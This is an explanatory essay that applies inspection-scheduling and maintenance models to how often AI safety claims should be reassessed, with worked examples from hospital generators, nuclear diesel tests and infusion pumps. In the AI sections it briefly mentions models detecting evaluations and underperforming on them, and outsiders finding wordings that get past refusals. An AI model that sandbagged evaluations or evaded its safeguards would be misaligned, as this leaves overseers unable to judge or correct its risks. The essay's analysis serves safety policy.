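# How often to reassess an AI system: lessons from inspection scheduling and condition-based maintenance

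## What an inspection interval trades off

An inspection interval is the time between one check of a system and the next. Since the 1960s, reliability engineers have studied how long that interval should be for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. AI developers now face a version of the same problem. A company tests a model, concludes from the results that it is safe enough, and releases it. Those results apply to the model as it was that week and to how people were using it then, so the company has to decide when to reassess whether it is safe.

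*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the basic tradeoff: inspecting more often costs more but reduces how long a system stays down before its failure is found. The yearly cost of inspections is very high at short intervals and halves each time the interval doubles. The yearly cost of undiscovered faults starts near zero and rises as the interval grows. Plotted against the interval, the sum of the two costs forms a lopsided valley, with the best interval at the bottom.

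Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a plant where two defects arise each day and each takes about a month on average to cause a breakdown. Each breakdown or inspection stops the plant for 30 minutes, and an inspection finds 70% of the defects present. Wang concludes that the staff should inspect weekly. On Wang's formulas, the plant loses about 31 minutes a day with daily inspections, about 14 with weekly inspections and about 24 with inspections every three weeks. Any interval from four days to a week keeps the loss within a minute a day of the minimum. Kaio and Osaki found much the same when they compared the exact optimum for one case with three simpler approximations. The worst of the three raised the cost by less than half a percent, and they advised engineers to use a convenient method and not worry about the difference. A scheduler who knows the rates at which things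 go wrong therefore needs only a rough interval. A large error in the rates can matter much more, and nobody has good figures for those rates in AI systems yet.

### Faults, and how long they go unnoticed

Wang uses a car exhaust to explain what an inspection can catch. Rust eats through the bracket that holds up the exhaust, and eventually the exhaust drops onto the road. The rusted bracket is a defect, a fault that has done no harm yet, and the drop is the failure to be prevented. A mechanic who looked under the car could have found the rust weeks or months earlier, but the driver, who never looks there, gets practically no warning. Engineers use the term "delay time" for the time from when a defect could first be found to when it causes a failure. It depends on who is looking as well as on how quickly the bracket rusts.

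Loss of pressure in a fire extinguisher is a hidden failure. The extinguisher looks the same as before, so nobody learns of the loss until someone tests it or a fire breaks out.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a fault arises, given that none has arisen so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares it to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. For most products, the rate follows a bathtub curve. It starts high, drops within weeks or months as manufacturing mistakes show up, stays level for most of the product's useful life, and climbs again as materials wear out. The best times to inspect depend on how the rate changes. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, the hazard rate rises with age, so the best gaps between checks shrink. The first check comes after about 123 units of time,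 the second about 77 units later, and the third about 70 after that.

Measuring the hazard rate requires failures, so the makers of a product that hardly ever fails have almost no data to show how reliable it is, a problem NIST calls a paradox.

Inspections also miss defects. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds a defect that is present. The simplest models assume that this probability is one, but Wang found no support for that assumption in the case studies that had used the delay-time approach. Kaio and Osaki add the opposite error, the false alarm, in which an inspection reports a defect that is not there.

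Exposure is the expected time a fault exists before anyone acts on it. Suppose a caretaker tests the fire extinguishers every January, and one loses pressure at a random time during the year. On average, it will be useless for six months before the next test. If the test catches only half of the flat extinguishers, the average rises to eighteen months, because every miss adds a year. Running the same poor test twice a year reduces the average to nine months, which is still longer than the six months with one good test a year. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault, so they understate the exposure if the test can't detect one kind of leak and misses it every time.

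Most inspection models also assume stationarity and renewal. A process is stationary if its rates and probabilities stay the same over time. A cyclist who takes the same road to work has about the same chance of a puncture in May as in June, unless building work starts along the road and leaves nails on it. Renewal means that repair returns the system to the same starting state, so that past cycles predict future ones. Replacing a torch's battery does this, but patching an inner tube may not. According to NIST, a repair can leave a system as good as new, better or worse. When both assumptions hold, an engineer can work out the best interval once and keep to it.

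### From checking schedules to sensors

According to NIST, reliability theory grew out of the calculations nineteenth-century insurers used to set premiums. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a paper on checking schedules in 1963, and 25 years later Kaio and Osaki still called its inspection policy the most famous. The policy applies to a unit whose failure only an inspection reveals, like the extinguisher, and gives the sequence of checking times with the lowest expected cost. Users had to find the first checking time by laborious trial and error, and the method worked only for some patterns of ageing. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a shortcut, which treats checks as so frequent that they form a continuous stream whose density varies over time. It also gives a schedule for people who do not know the probability of failure, designed to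 keep the worst-case cost as low as possible.

Christer first mentioned the delay time in 1976, in work on the maintenance of buildings. In *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*, Christer and Waller (1984) extended the idea to industrial plant, where a defect usually shows up as heat, noise or vibration before the machine stops. Dekker and Scarf later compared this family of models with cancer screening, in which doctors also hope to find the disease after it becomes detectable but before it does harm. Other researchers dropped the assumption that inspections are perfect, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss a problem.

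These models mostly produce a time-based schedule, with inspections fixed in advance by the calendar or by hours of use. A dental check-up every six months is an example. In a condition-based schedule, the timing depends on a measured sign of the system's state. For example, a driver replaces a tyre when the tread has worn down to the marker.

Overhauling equipment more often does not always make it safer, though maintenance engineers long assumed it did. In a report prepared for United Airlines in 1978, Nowlan and Heap wrote that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the age, as quoted by WBDG, an online guide for the building industry. The French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur explains that in most of the cases they identified, the probability of failure did not rise steadily with time. If an old part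 is no more likely to fail than a new one, replacing it at a set age does not prevent failures, and the mechanic does better to look for signs that this particular part is failing. The finding was about replacing parts by age, and regular inspection is still needed even when age doesn't affect the risk, as with the yearly test of an extinguisher that is equally likely to leak in any year.

Nowlan and Heap kept both methods. According to Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, their programme's scheduled tasks included inspecting an item for a potential failure and reworking an item before it reached a set age. Sensors have since made the condition-based part much easier, because instruments can record a machine's temperature or vibration all day, and a reading outside the normal range can prompt an inspection. A trigger is a measured change or event that starts an inspection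 or reassessment before its scheduled date.

Many inspection schedules depend on both elapsed time and the condition of the thing inspected. The US Army Corps of Engineers (2026) routinely inspects its bridges every 24 months by default, with criteria for lengthening or shortening the interval. Car owners do something similar when they book a service once a year, or earlier if a warning light comes on.

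### The same terms for AI systems

The engineering vocabulary carries over to AI roughly as follows.

| Engineering term | Counterpart for an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| Inspection | Reassessment: repeating the tests and reasoning behind a claim that the system is safe enough |
| Defect | A safety claim that has stopped being true, before any harm has come of it |
| Failure | Actual harm |
| Hidden failure | A safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous requests, that has stopped working with no sign of it in ordinary use |
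| Hazard rate | The chance per month that a safety claim stops being true |
| Detection probability | The chance that a reassessment reveals a false claim |
| Exposure | The expected time for which people go on relying on a false claim |
| Renewal | The assumption that fixing and reassessing the system puts everyone back at the same starting point |

Each term of this analogy needs testing. A garage sees thousands of similar brackets and can count how many rust through in a year. An AI developer has only a handful of leading models, no two alike, so NIST's paradox is more severe. An AI model may also react to being inspected, which a bracket does not. The definition of deception in the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming in it. When that happens, the detection probability depends partly on the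 AI model being inspected, and models of extinguisher inspection don't account for this.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says technical and policy research is still needed on when and how developers should update these cases after deployment. In the meantime, companies including Anthropic have had to set reassessment schedules.

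Part of the difficulty is that a safety claim can become false for different reasons. The claim that a front-door lock is good enough can become false because the lock wears out, because the family starts keeping jewellery in the house, or because somebody publishes a video showing how to open that make of lock with a hairpin. In the last case, every lock of that make protects less than it did before, although the locks themselves haven't changed.

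All of this has a parallel in AI. A developer can change the model itself by training it further, or change what it can do by giving it new tools or more computation for each answer. Even if the model stays the same, its use and surroundings can change as customers build it into new products or trust it with riskier work. Outsiders can also discover new techniques, such as a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals, or a method that draws out abilities the original testers never saw. The developer knows when it made its own changes, and it may learn of a new use from its customers or its logs. But anyone can discover a new technique, and the discovery doesn't change the model, so there is nothing in the model for monitoring to detect.

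The *Code of Practice* is a voluntary text meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It was developed by 13 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers who sign it commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been "materially undermined", for example by material changes in the model's capabilities or use, or by developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations. If a developer deliberately changes a released model, it must complete the reassessment before putting the changed version on the market, which in principle eliminates the exposure from that change.

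The Code backs up its triggers with a fixed schedule. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One of the exceptions covers a model whose capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools and access let it do) have not changed since the last report. An outsider's new technique can leave all three unchanged, unless a newly discovered ability counts as a new one. The six-month rule then does not apply, and an update depends on the trigger, which works only if somebody at the company hears of the technique and understands what it means. Engineers would normally use scheduled inspections to find a fault like this, which gives no warning. The Code allows for such inspections, because signatories also commit to lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they may define by time, training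 computation or who has access. How much these tests help depends on where each company sets the points and whether its testers try the new techniques.

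## Standby generators: faults that only a test reveals

A hospital's emergency generator stands idle until the mains supply fails. If its starter battery dies in March and the next power cut comes in September, the generator will look ready for six months but be unable to start. The dead battery is a hidden failure, and the only way to find it before the power cut is to try starting the engine. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's 1963 checking model can be used to calculate how often to run this test.

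### The checking model and the square-root rule

Kaio and Osaki list the model's assumptions. A single unit goes into service at time zero, and its owner knows the probability that it will have failed by any given age. Only a check reveals a failure. Each check takes no time, never misses a failure and doesn't damage the unit. The owner fixes the checking times in advance and keeps to them until a check finds a failure. In Nakagawa's version, from the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the owner then replaces the unit at once and the cycle starts again, which is the renewal assumption.

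Each check costs c1, and each unit of time between a failure and the check that finds it costs c2. A dead generator does a hospital no harm while the mains supply works, so c2 is an average. If power cuts come twice a year and each cut without a backup does $100,000 of harm, c2 is $200,000 a year.

Suppose that the hazard rate h is constant and the owner checks at equal intervals T. There are 1/T checks a year, so checking costs c1/T a year. Faults arise about h times a year, as long as the generator works most of the time. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts half an interval before the next check and costs c2·T/2. Multiplying by h gives the yearly cost of undetected faults, and the total is

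cost per year ≈ c1/T + c2·h·T/2

At the bottom of the valley, a slightly longer interval saves exactly as much on checks as it adds in undetected faults. In terms of calculus, the slope of the total, −c1/T² + c2·h/2, is zero there. So c1/T² equals c2·h/2, which means that T² = 2·c1/(c2·h), and the best interval is

T = √(2·c1/(c2·h))

Retailers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock, as Nakagawa points out in his textbook. The cost of placing an order replaces c1, the cost of holding stock replaces c2, and the rate of demand replaces h.

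If a generator has a hazard rate (h) of 0.1 a year, it develops about one fault every ten years. Suppose a check costs $1,000 (c1) and an undetected fault costs $200,000 a year (c2). Then T = √(2·c1 / (c2·h)) = √(2,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.316 years, so the hospital should start its generator about every 3.8 months.

| Interval | Checks, per year | Undetected faults, per year | Total, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
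| 1.9 months | $6,300 | $1,600 | $7,900 |
| 3.8 months (best) | $3,200 | $3,200 | $6,300 |
| 7.6 months | $1,600 | $6,300 | $7,900 |
| 15.2 months | $800 | $12,600 | $13,400 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. The rule is an approximation because it treats the chance of a fault between two checks as small. The textbook also gives an exact condition for minimizing the expected cost up to the discovery of the fault, and using it in this example shortens the interval by less than a day.

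If the hazard is four times as high, at 0.4 a year, the best interval halves to 1.9 months. The square root also reduces the effect of a bad estimate. An owner who estimates the hazard at 0.1 when it is 0.4 checks half as often as would be best and pays about 25% too much. If the true hazard is sixteen times the estimate, the interval is four times too long and the cost roughly doubles. Errors in c2 have the same effect, because c2 and h appear in the formula only as a product. An AI developer who can estimate the product of hazard and harm to within a factor of four therefore loses little by using this rule, if its other assumptions hold.

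### A hazard that changes with age

Equal intervals between checks are best when the hazard is constant, meaning that a generator is no more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its second. They are not best when the hazard changes with age. For that case, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's exact method starts with a guess at the time of the first check. A reasonable guess is when the expected loss from an earlier failure equals the cost of the check. The method then computes each later gap from the one before it. If the gaps start to grow, the guess was too late, and if a gap comes out negative, it was too early. In either case, the user has to start again with a new guess.

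Keller's shortcut of 1974, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoids the guessing. Let n(t) be the number of checks per unit of time at age t. The gap between checks at that age is about 1/n(t), so a fault lasts about half of that before a check finds it. While the unit still works, the cost per unit of time is c1·n(t) + c2·h(t)/(2·n(t)). This is the earlier sum with 1/n(t) in place of T, and the same algebra, carried out separately for each age, gives

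n(t) = √(c2·h(t)/(2·c1))

To turn this into a schedule, the owner adds up n(t) from time zero and makes a check each time the running total reaches a whole number.

The gaps between checks shrink as the hazard rises because a check costs the same at any age, while a week without checks costs more when a fault is more likely to arise that week. Doubling the hazard shortens the gap by about 29%. If the hazard falls, as it does in the early part of the bathtub curve, the gaps grow, and if it rises exponentially, they shrink towards zero.

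Nakagawa's textbook compares Keller's schedule with the exact one for a unit whose hazard rate rises in proportion to its age. With time measured in hours, the exact method puts the first check at 206 hours, followed by gaps of 102 and 85 hours, and the gap before the fourteenth check is 47 hours. Keller's formula puts the first check at 178 hours, followed by gaps of about 105 and 88 hours, and the gap before the fourteenth check is 50 hours. Keller's first check is nearly 30 hours early, but the later gaps differ by only a few hours, and the textbook recommends Keller's method for use in the field because it is so easy to compute. Munford and Shahani proposed another simple method, which times each check so that the chance of a failure since the last one is always the same. This also makes the gaps shrink as the hazard rises.

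### Tests that miss faults

A real test can miss a fault. The engine may start on a warm afternoon with a battery that would fail on a cold night. Suppose for now that each test has the same independent probability r of detecting the fault.

The fault arises at a random point between two tests, so the next test is T/2 away on average. With a detection probability of r, it takes 1/r tests on average to find the fault, just as it takes two tosses on average to get heads from a coin. The first of those tests comes after T/2, and each of the other 1/r − 1 adds a full interval. The exposure is therefore

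T/2 + T·(1/r − 1) = T·(1/r − 1/2)

For a test that finds half the faults, this comes to one and a half intervals, or the eighteen months of the fire extinguishers.

Replacing T/2 with this exposure in the cost formula changes the best interval to √(c1/(c2·h·(1/r − 1/2))), which agrees with Kaio and Osaki's more general result. If the hospital's test finds only half the faults, the best interval drops from 3.8 months to 2.2, and the total cost rises from about $6,300 a year to about $11,000. Testing more often recovers only part of the loss from missed faults. The hospital could pay $3,000 for a perfect test, three times the price of the poor one, and be no worse off.

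Kaio and Osaki also found that when tests can miss faults, equal intervals are slightly suboptimal, even if the hazard is constant. In one of their examples, where the test misses one failure in ten, the best schedule has a first interval of 15.1 units of time and later intervals of 13.4. The first is longer because they assume new equipment works, whereas equipment that has just passed a fallible test might already have failed.

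The formula also holds only if the fault is present whenever someone tests. Nakagawa's textbook covers digital equipment with intermittent faults, which come and go, so a test finds one only if it is present at that moment. In one example, the equipment works for 24 hours on average before a fault appears, and the fault lasts 2.4 hours. The best interval is about six hours, but each test has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault. It takes 19 tests, spread over nearly five days, to have an 80% chance of catching one. An AI model that gives a dangerous answer only occasionally poses a similar problem, since one safe answer to a question is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

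Some faults never show up in a test. A stored missile must survive the stress of flight, which testers on the ground cannot reproduce. The textbook therefore splits the missile's hazard into one part from faults that tests can find and another from faults they cannot. Each round of testing and repair returns the first part to its as-new level, while the second keeps rising until a complete overhaul.

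Suppose that the missile's total hazard is 0.1 a year, that its reliability must stay above 80%, and that an overhaul costs ten times as much as a test. If a tenth of the hazard comes from faults that tests cannot detect, the cheapest plan is to test about every 16 months and overhaul after nearly 12 years. If half of it does, the overhaul must come in less than four years, and the yearly cost doubles. The best interval between tests then rises slightly, to about 18 months, because testing cannot reduce most of the extra risk. The exposure formula, by contrast, gives a shorter interval when tests detect less.

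An AI developer is in the same position as the missile's owner if an evaluation never tests the dangerous ability, or if the model underperforms every time it is evaluated. Repeating that evaluation does not help, so the developer needs a different kind of test.

### Limiting the chance of a dead generator

Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, offers a way to set the inspection interval for a hospital that is unwilling to put a price on a power cut in an operating theatre. The hospital chooses ε, the highest acceptable probability that the generator will not work when the mains supply fails, and checks the generator just often enough to keep that probability at or below ε.

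With a constant hazard, the chance that the generator is dead is close to zero just after a good check and rises to about h·T just before the next. If power cuts are rare and repairs quick, a cut finds it dead with an average probability of about h·T/2. Keeping this below ε means that

T ≤ 2·ε/h

For the generator with a hazard of 0.1 a year and a limit of 1%, this gives an interval of 2.4 months. The cost-based interval of 3.8 months would have allowed a probability of about 1.6%. An interval set by a risk limit, as in aviation inspections, is more sensitive to the hazard than one set by the square-root rule. If the hazard is four times as high, the interval must fall to a quarter, or about 18 days. The hospital no longer needs to know c2, but an error in h now matters more.

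Nakagawa's model also allows for repair time and any pattern of ageing, but it assumes that a check or repair leaves the generator as good as new. Nakagawa found this assumption implausible and worked out a second version, in which a check only shows whether the generator works and leaves its age unchanged.

In the worked examples, the best interval between checks is the one with the lowest cost. Power cuts happen six times a year, a check costs $3, a repair costs $30 and takes a day on average, and the generator becomes more likely to fail as it ages. If its mean life is 2,000 hours and failing in a power cut costs $150, the best interval is 439 hours, or about 18 days. It falls to 330 hours if the failure costs $350. When checks leave the generator's age unchanged, the two intervals become 594 and 318 hours, so assuming that a check renews the generator can lengthen or shorten the best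 interval. Extending the power cut from six minutes to 20 hours and including the chance that the generator breaks down while running raised the best interval only from 439 hours to 446.

Nakagawa found that, with a constant hazard and instant repairs, the cheapest policy is never to check the generator if having a dead one in a power cut costs little more than a check and a repair together. At hospitals and nuclear power plants, the losses would be far greater than that.

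### Nuclear plants and their diesels

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, diesel generators supply it, typically two or more for each reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience setting their test intervals.

The NRC's *Periodic Testing of Diesel Generator Units Used as Onsite Electric Power Systems* (1977) set a target for generators to start and take up their load 99% of the time. Before a plant opened, its owner had to show 69 valid tests in a row with no failures. A generator that exactly met the target would do this about half the time, so passing was only modest evidence that the target had been met.

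Once the plant was running, the interval depended on its record over the last 100 valid tests. If there had been no more than one failure, staff tested each diesel at least every 31 days. Two failures cut the interval to 14 days, three cut it to 7, and four or more cut it to 3. The interval shrank much faster than it would under either of the models. If four failures instead of one meant four times the hazard, the square-root rule would cut the interval from 31 days to about 16, and a fixed limit on risk would cut it to about 8.

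The NRC also had to consider faults that several diesels share. If each of two generators is dead 1.6% of the time and their faults are unrelated, both are dead only about 1/4,000 of the time. But contaminated fuel could stop both at once. Plants normally tested their diesels one at a time, but at least every ten years they had to start them together, to help find weaknesses that separate tests would miss. *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System* (Aven, 2009) later extended the checking model to systems with several components. In this version, the owner overhauls the whole system when a test shows that it still works but that one more step of deterioration in some component would stop it.

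### When tests cause wear

The checking model assumes that tests do no harm. The diesel tests imitated the worst accident the plants had to prepare for, the break of a large cooling pipe. *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) reports that a 5,000 to 10,000 horsepower engine had to go from standstill to full speed in 10 to 12 seconds and to full load within 45 seconds. In these fast cold starts, nobody warmed or oiled the engine beforehand.

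The NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983) reported the industry's worry that the tests were wearing out the engines. The NRC staff's *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984) concluded that they were. Plants could then reduce the fast cold starts to one every 184 days and warm and oil the engines before the other tests. In a later notice about engines that had failed far short of their design lives, the NRC said there was reason to believe that testing requirements had made existing problems worse. Months before one of these failures, the plant had found metal in the engine oil and attributed it to normal wear in new bearings.

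An emergency diesel runs for few hours, so tests make up much of its running time. Gustafson and Kotowski, in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, blamed many ageing problems on the combination of fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long periods of idleness. The study that Beckjord summarised drew on 1,984 diesel generator failures between 1965 and 1984. Vibration, sudden heating and extreme loads accounted for 27% of them, the largest share of any group of causes. That figure does not isolate the effect of tests, because engines vibrate whenever they run. Still, the study's experts identified fast starts as the only major source of ageing that plants could largely remove.

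The NRC's rule of testing more often after failures could therefore lead to still more failures and more tests. A worn engine failed more tests, and the plant responded with up to ten times as many starts. Beckjord reported that the failure record could also take a year or more to show a fall in reliability from 98% to 92%, and that even a sensitive criterion had only a 60% chance of detecting it.

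The researchers proposed gentler monthly tests in which the engine took about 30 seconds to reach full speed. Staff would record about 50 measurements, such as oil pressure, three times during each test, giving about 150 readings a month instead of a single pass or fail. Many of these readings could reveal a developing problem before the engine failed to start. The researchers also advised against taking engines apart just to look inside, because the failure data suggested that this could make later failures more likely.

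In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, a study for the NRC, Kim, Martorell and colleagues compared the risk of core damage that a test causes with the risk from the faults it finds. One case was a test of the valves that shut off the steam lines from the reactor. Each test had a 6.7% chance of disturbing the plant enough to force a shutdown, which carries a small risk of its own.

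With a test every 91 days, the tests caused a risk of about 1.8 in ten million per reactor-year, and faults that arose between tests added 5.2 in ten million. Testing more often increases the risk from tests and reduces the risk from faults, and the two are equal at an interval of 54 days. The formula for total risk has the same form as the cost formula for the hospital's generator, with the risk from a test in place of its price, so the total risk is also lowest at 54 days. At least one plant was testing its valves every two weeks. On the same figures, those tests would have caused more than ten times as much risk as the faults that arose between them.

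Kim and colleagues concluded that plants could extend the interval between tests from 91 days to 150 without undue risk. The total would rise from 7.0 to 9.6 in ten million, a 38% increase on a very small number. They advised against more than doubling an interval, because operators who rarely perform a test may make more mistakes when they do.

Harm to the diesels builds up with each start. Kim and colleagues estimated that monthly tests prevent more risk than they cause for the first 61 tests after an overhaul, or about five years. Quarterly tests do so for the first 111, or about 28 years, because more faults accumulate between tests for each one to detect. Quarterly testing is not safer, however. When the tests no longer prevent more risk than they cause, the total risk is about three times as high on the quarterly schedule as on the monthly one. The estimates combine data from different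 engines, and Kim and colleagues recommended that a plant use figures for its own.

Harm from testing fits into the square-root rule as part of c1, as long as each test does the same amount of harm. An evaluation does not wear out an AI model, but it can make the test less useful. If the questions end up in training data, later models may score well on them without being any safer, so c1 should include the cost of writing new questions.

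### Longer intervals on risk grounds

The NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) let plants apply to drop the accelerated 14-day, 7-day and 3-day test intervals and keep testing at least every 31 days, regardless of past failures. In return, plants had to start a maintenance programme within 90 days that looked for and corrected the root cause of individual failures. They also had to balance preventing failures against the time equipment spent out of service for monitoring and maintenance.

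Plants have lengthened other intervals for practical reasons. Some tests are only convenient while a reactor is shut down for refuelling, and many plants moved from refuelling every 18 months to every 24. The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* allowed them to lengthen the test intervals to match. With the usual allowance of 25% for late tests, the longest permitted gap rose from 22.5 months to 30. Under the square-root rule, lengthening the best interval by a third would raise the total cost by only about 4%, though the increase would be larger for a plant that was already testing too rarely.

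Plants can also change test frequencies based on calculated risk. Under NEI (2007), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, the plant estimates how a new interval would affect the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. It also adds up the effects of all such changes, since several extensions that each seem harmless might together pose a significant risk. After the change, a panel reviews the interval periodically and adjusts it if necessary, and the plant reassesses it whenever staff update the risk model.

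## Hospital infusion pumps: defects that give warning before failure

An infusion pump delivers fluid or drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Hospitals use their pumps heavily, so staff soon notice when one breaks down, whereas they need inspections to discover a dead standby generator. Technicians inspect a pump to find parts that have started to go wrong while it still works, because it is far better to replace a part in the workshop than to have the pump stop at a patient's bedside.

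### Two stages before a failure

The delay-time model divides the life of a part into two stages. The first lasts until an inspection could find a defect, and the second, called the delay time, lasts from then until the part fails. The part keeps working through both stages, and their lengths vary randomly from part to part.

In the checking model used for generators, every day that a failure stays hidden adds a cost, whereas in the delay-time model each failure adds a fixed cost. Wang considers the checking model right for fire extinguishers but unrealistic for most machines, whose operators would notice a breakdown at once. For an AI system, the delay time would run from when a reassessment could first show that a safety claim is false to when someone is harmed as a result.

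To work out how many failures a schedule allows, let λ be the number of defects that arise per day, and let F(t) be the probability that a defect's delay time is no longer than t. Staff inspect every T days, and for now each inspection finds and removes every defect present. Consider a defect that arises t days before the next inspection. It causes a failure before that inspection if its delay time is shorter than t, which has probability F(t). Defects arise at a steady rate, so adding up over all values of t from 0 to T gives

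expected failures per interval = λ·∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

If each failure stops the plant for a time d_f and each inspection stops it for d_s, the downtime per unit of time is

D(T) = (d_f·λ·∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt + d_s) / (T + d_s)

In Wang's example of a plant where two defects arise each day, the delay time follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.03 a day. A defect therefore has about a 3% chance of causing a failure each day, however long it has been present, and the mean delay time is 33 days. F(t) is then 1 − e^(−0.03t), and the integral is T − (1 − e^(−0.03T))/0.03.

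For weekly inspections the integral is 0.69, so the plant has about 1.4 failures a week, and the inspection catches the other 12.6 of the 14 defects that arise. Each failure or inspection takes 30 minutes, so the plant loses about 71 minutes a week, or 10 a day. It would lose about 30 minutes a day with daily inspections, nearly all of it to the inspections themselves, and about 13 minutes a day with fortnightly inspections. With no inspections, every defect would end in a failure and the plant would lose an hour a day.

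The best interval is about six days. The square-root rule for generators gives almost the same answer, 5.8 days, with λ times 0.03 in place of the hazard h. The answers are close because the chance that a waiting defect fails grows in proportion to time over a short interval.

*Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance* (Redmond, 1997) derives a condition for when inspections are worthwhile. If nobody had ever inspected Wang's plant, about 67 defects would be present at any moment, which is two a day times the mean delay time of 33 days. An inspection would prevent 67 failures and require one stoppage, assuming the staff could repair everything in 30 minutes. But if the mean delay time were less than about half a day, fewer than one defect would be present on average. Inspections would then cause more downtime than they prevented, and the plant would do better to repair breakdowns as they occurred.

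### Why the spread of delay times matters

Reliability-centred maintenance, the approach Nowlan and Heap described for airlines, uses a concept similar to the delay time. Its planners estimate the interval between a potential failure, which an inspector could detect, and the failure itself. Wang objects that they treat this interval as constant.

If every defect in Wang's plant gave exactly 33 days' warning, staff could inspect every 33 days, catch every defect, and lose less than a minute a day. If warning times were exponentially distributed with the same mean, 37% of defects would cause a failure before the next inspection on the same schedule, and the plant would lose about 23 minutes a day. The average warning time is therefore a poor guide to how often to inspect unless most warnings last about that long.

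Scarf, Cavalcante and Lopes, in *Delay-time modelling of a critical system subject to random inspections*, compared delay times with the same mean but different spreads. When most delay times were fairly close to the mean, the best interval was 80% longer than with exponentially distributed ones, total cost was 38% lower, and the average time between failures was seven times as long.

They also studied inspections at random times, which might happen because production takes priority over maintenance. With exponential delay times and the same average frequency, random inspections cost 18% more than regular ones, and the average time between failures dropped from 58 units to 36. With the more predictable delay times, random inspections cost 57% more. The long gaps between inspections add more failures than the short gaps prevent. Random inspections were cheaper than regular ones, by 6%, only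 when delay times were exponential and inspections cost nothing, as might happen if staff looked at a machine whenever it had stopped for some other reason.

### When inspections miss defects

Now let each inspection have a detection probability of r, as in the generator example. A defect can then survive one inspection and cause a failure in a later interval. If it arose n intervals ago, it has escaped n inspections, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and it causes a failure in the current interval if its delay time ends there. Adding these older defects to the new ones gives

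failures per interval = λ·∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt + λ·Σ (1 − r)ⁿ·∫₀ᵀ [F(t + nT) − F(t + (n − 1)T)] dt

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For exponential delay times with mean μ, Redmond gives a simpler formula for the share of defects that end in a failure:

1 − r·μ·(1 − e^(−T/μ)) / (T·(1 − (1 − r)·e^(−T/μ)))

For Wang's plant, the two formulas give these results:

| Interval | Defects that cause a failure, r = 1 | Downtime per day, r = 1 | Defects that cause a failure, r = 0.7 | Downtime per day, r = 0.7 |
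| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1% | 30 min | 3% | 31 min |
| 5 days | 7% | 10 min | 12% | 13 min |
| 7 days | 10% | 10 min | 17% | 14 min |
| 14 days | 18% | 13 min | 29% | 19 min |
| 30 days | 34% | 21 min | 47% | 29 min |

With a detection probability of 0.7, weekly inspections allow 2.3 failures a week instead of 1.4. The best interval shortens only from about six days to five, and the loss at that interval rises by about a third. In Redmond's example, which uses costs instead of downtime, the same drop in detection probability shortens the best interval from 5.1 units of time to 4.7. Poor inspections therefore increase the loss much more than they change the schedule, because a slow defect that escapes one inspection will usually still be there at the next. The formula assumes that the detection probability, r, is fixed, which would not hold for AI tests that become less able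 to detect defects as models improve.

The detection probability is hard to measure. Wang describes a case study of a copper works in north-west England, whose main press handled 70% of its products. In 1993 the works began stopping the press for about two hours at the start of each week for inspection and repairs. According to the company, the share of time lost fell from 7.8% to 5.8%.

The researchers estimated from records of breakdowns and repairs that an inspection found 90% of the defects present. The standard error was three and a half times the estimate, so the records revealed almost nothing about how many defects the staff were missing. The records also suggested that about 55% of defects caused a failure immediately, although this figure was also uncertain. If it was right, inspecting the press more often could have prevented at most 45% of the failures.

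### Asking the technicians

Delay times have to be estimated because nobody sees when a defect first becomes detectable, and repairing a defect found at an inspection means nobody learns when it would have caused a failure. From 1984, Christer and others asked technicians for these estimates. When technicians repaired a breakdown, they estimated how long ago an inspection could first have revealed the defect. When they found a defect at an inspection, they also estimated how much longer the repair could have waited. The delay time is the first estimate for a breakdown, and the sum of the two for a defect found at an inspection.

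Wang lists several problems with this. Collecting enough answers takes a long time if defects are rare, and technicians who filled in the forms with no analyst present made mistakes. Even honest and careful answers would be biased, because the chance of finding a defect at an inspection depends on its delay time. When staff inspect weekly, a defect with a delay time of two months is present at eight or nine inspections, while one with a delay time of two days usually causes a failure before the next inspection. Answers given at inspections therefore mostly describe defects with long delay times and overestimate the average, while answers given at breakdowns underestimate it.

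Redmond corrects the bias statistically and also checks the answers against what happened. The estimated delay times imply that a certain share of defects will cause a breakdown under the current schedule. If the observed share differs, the analyst stretches or shifts the estimates until the two match. This makes the model fit the current interval but does not guarantee good predictions for a much longer or shorter one. In an early study of a canning line, the predicted and observed shares matched closely. The managers adopted the interval the model recommended, which was close to the one they were already using.

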